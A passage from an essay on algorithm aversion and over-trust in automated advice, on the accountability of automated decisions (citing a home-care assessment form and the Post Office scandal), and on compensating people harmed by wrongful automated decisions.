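Later work shows that this is not a general dislike of machines. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. That preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Experts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their judgments less accurate.

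The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment followed wrong advice too readily, while the people in *Beyond AI advice* mostly ignored advice that would have corrected them. People can therefore trust machines either too much or too little.

Losing confidence after one error can be sensible if the error may come from a shared fault. Suppose a new system is probably sound, with an error rate of 1%, but has a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes it wrong half the time. If the first decision that anyone checks is wrong, the probability of a fault rises to:

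(0.05 × 0.5)/(0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%

Stopping to investigate would be the right response. The same slip by one of a thousand clerks would be weak evidence about the other 999. This doesn't justify the reaction of Dietvorst's participants, who saw a forecast's ordinary inaccuracy and had evidence that the model was better. An organisation can help people tell the two situations apart by publishing how many errors it expects and reporting when the number is unusual.

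### A stricter standard for machines

Demanding that a machine make half as many errors as a doctor, only because it is a machine, is a bias that harms patients, who must put up with the doctor's extra errors until the machine meets that standard. A demand for stronger evidence is easier to defend, because a single fault in the machine can affect every case and its operator usually produces the error figures.

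Accountability is a separate matter from accuracy. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, rejects the reply that defenders of automation often give to calls for explanation, which is that people can't fully explain their decisions either. Decisions about credit, jobs and benefits have mostly belonged to bureaucracies, which follow procedures because individual officials are biased and hard to read. Officials have to give reasons and let people challenge their decisions, so asking for the same protections when a machine takes over the work is not a new or stricter standard.

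The chapter gives an example of what is lost with them. An automated assessment for home care in the United States asked whether the applicant had any foot problems. An assessor recorded that one applicant had none, because that person was an amputee. Anyone with the authority to reconsider the form would have understood the mistake at once, but the software had no way to record the amputation.

It also cites the British Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on evidence from faulty accounting software. Innocent people had to prove that a computer they could not inspect was wrong. A lower fault rate would have meant fewer victims, but the remaining victims would have been just as unable to show what had happened.

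These protections cost money, and an agency that gives everybody a full hearing may lose what it saved by automating. It costs much less to tell people the decision and the main reasons for it, and to give them a way to add a missing fact. A person with authority to change the result can then review the cases that people contest, where possible before the harm becomes permanent. Human officials who decide without offering even this much deserve the same criticism.

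Compensation can partly make the offset real. The people who gain from a switch rarely compensate those who lose, but the organisation that saves money could. The United States has done something similar for vaccines since 1988, using a small tax on each dose to compensate people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove negligence. An operator that had to pay for each wrongful decision would also have to consider harms that now fall on others, and might decline to automate the cases where those harms are largest. It would still have to find the people it owed, and no payment could have given Lipps back the months she spent in jail.
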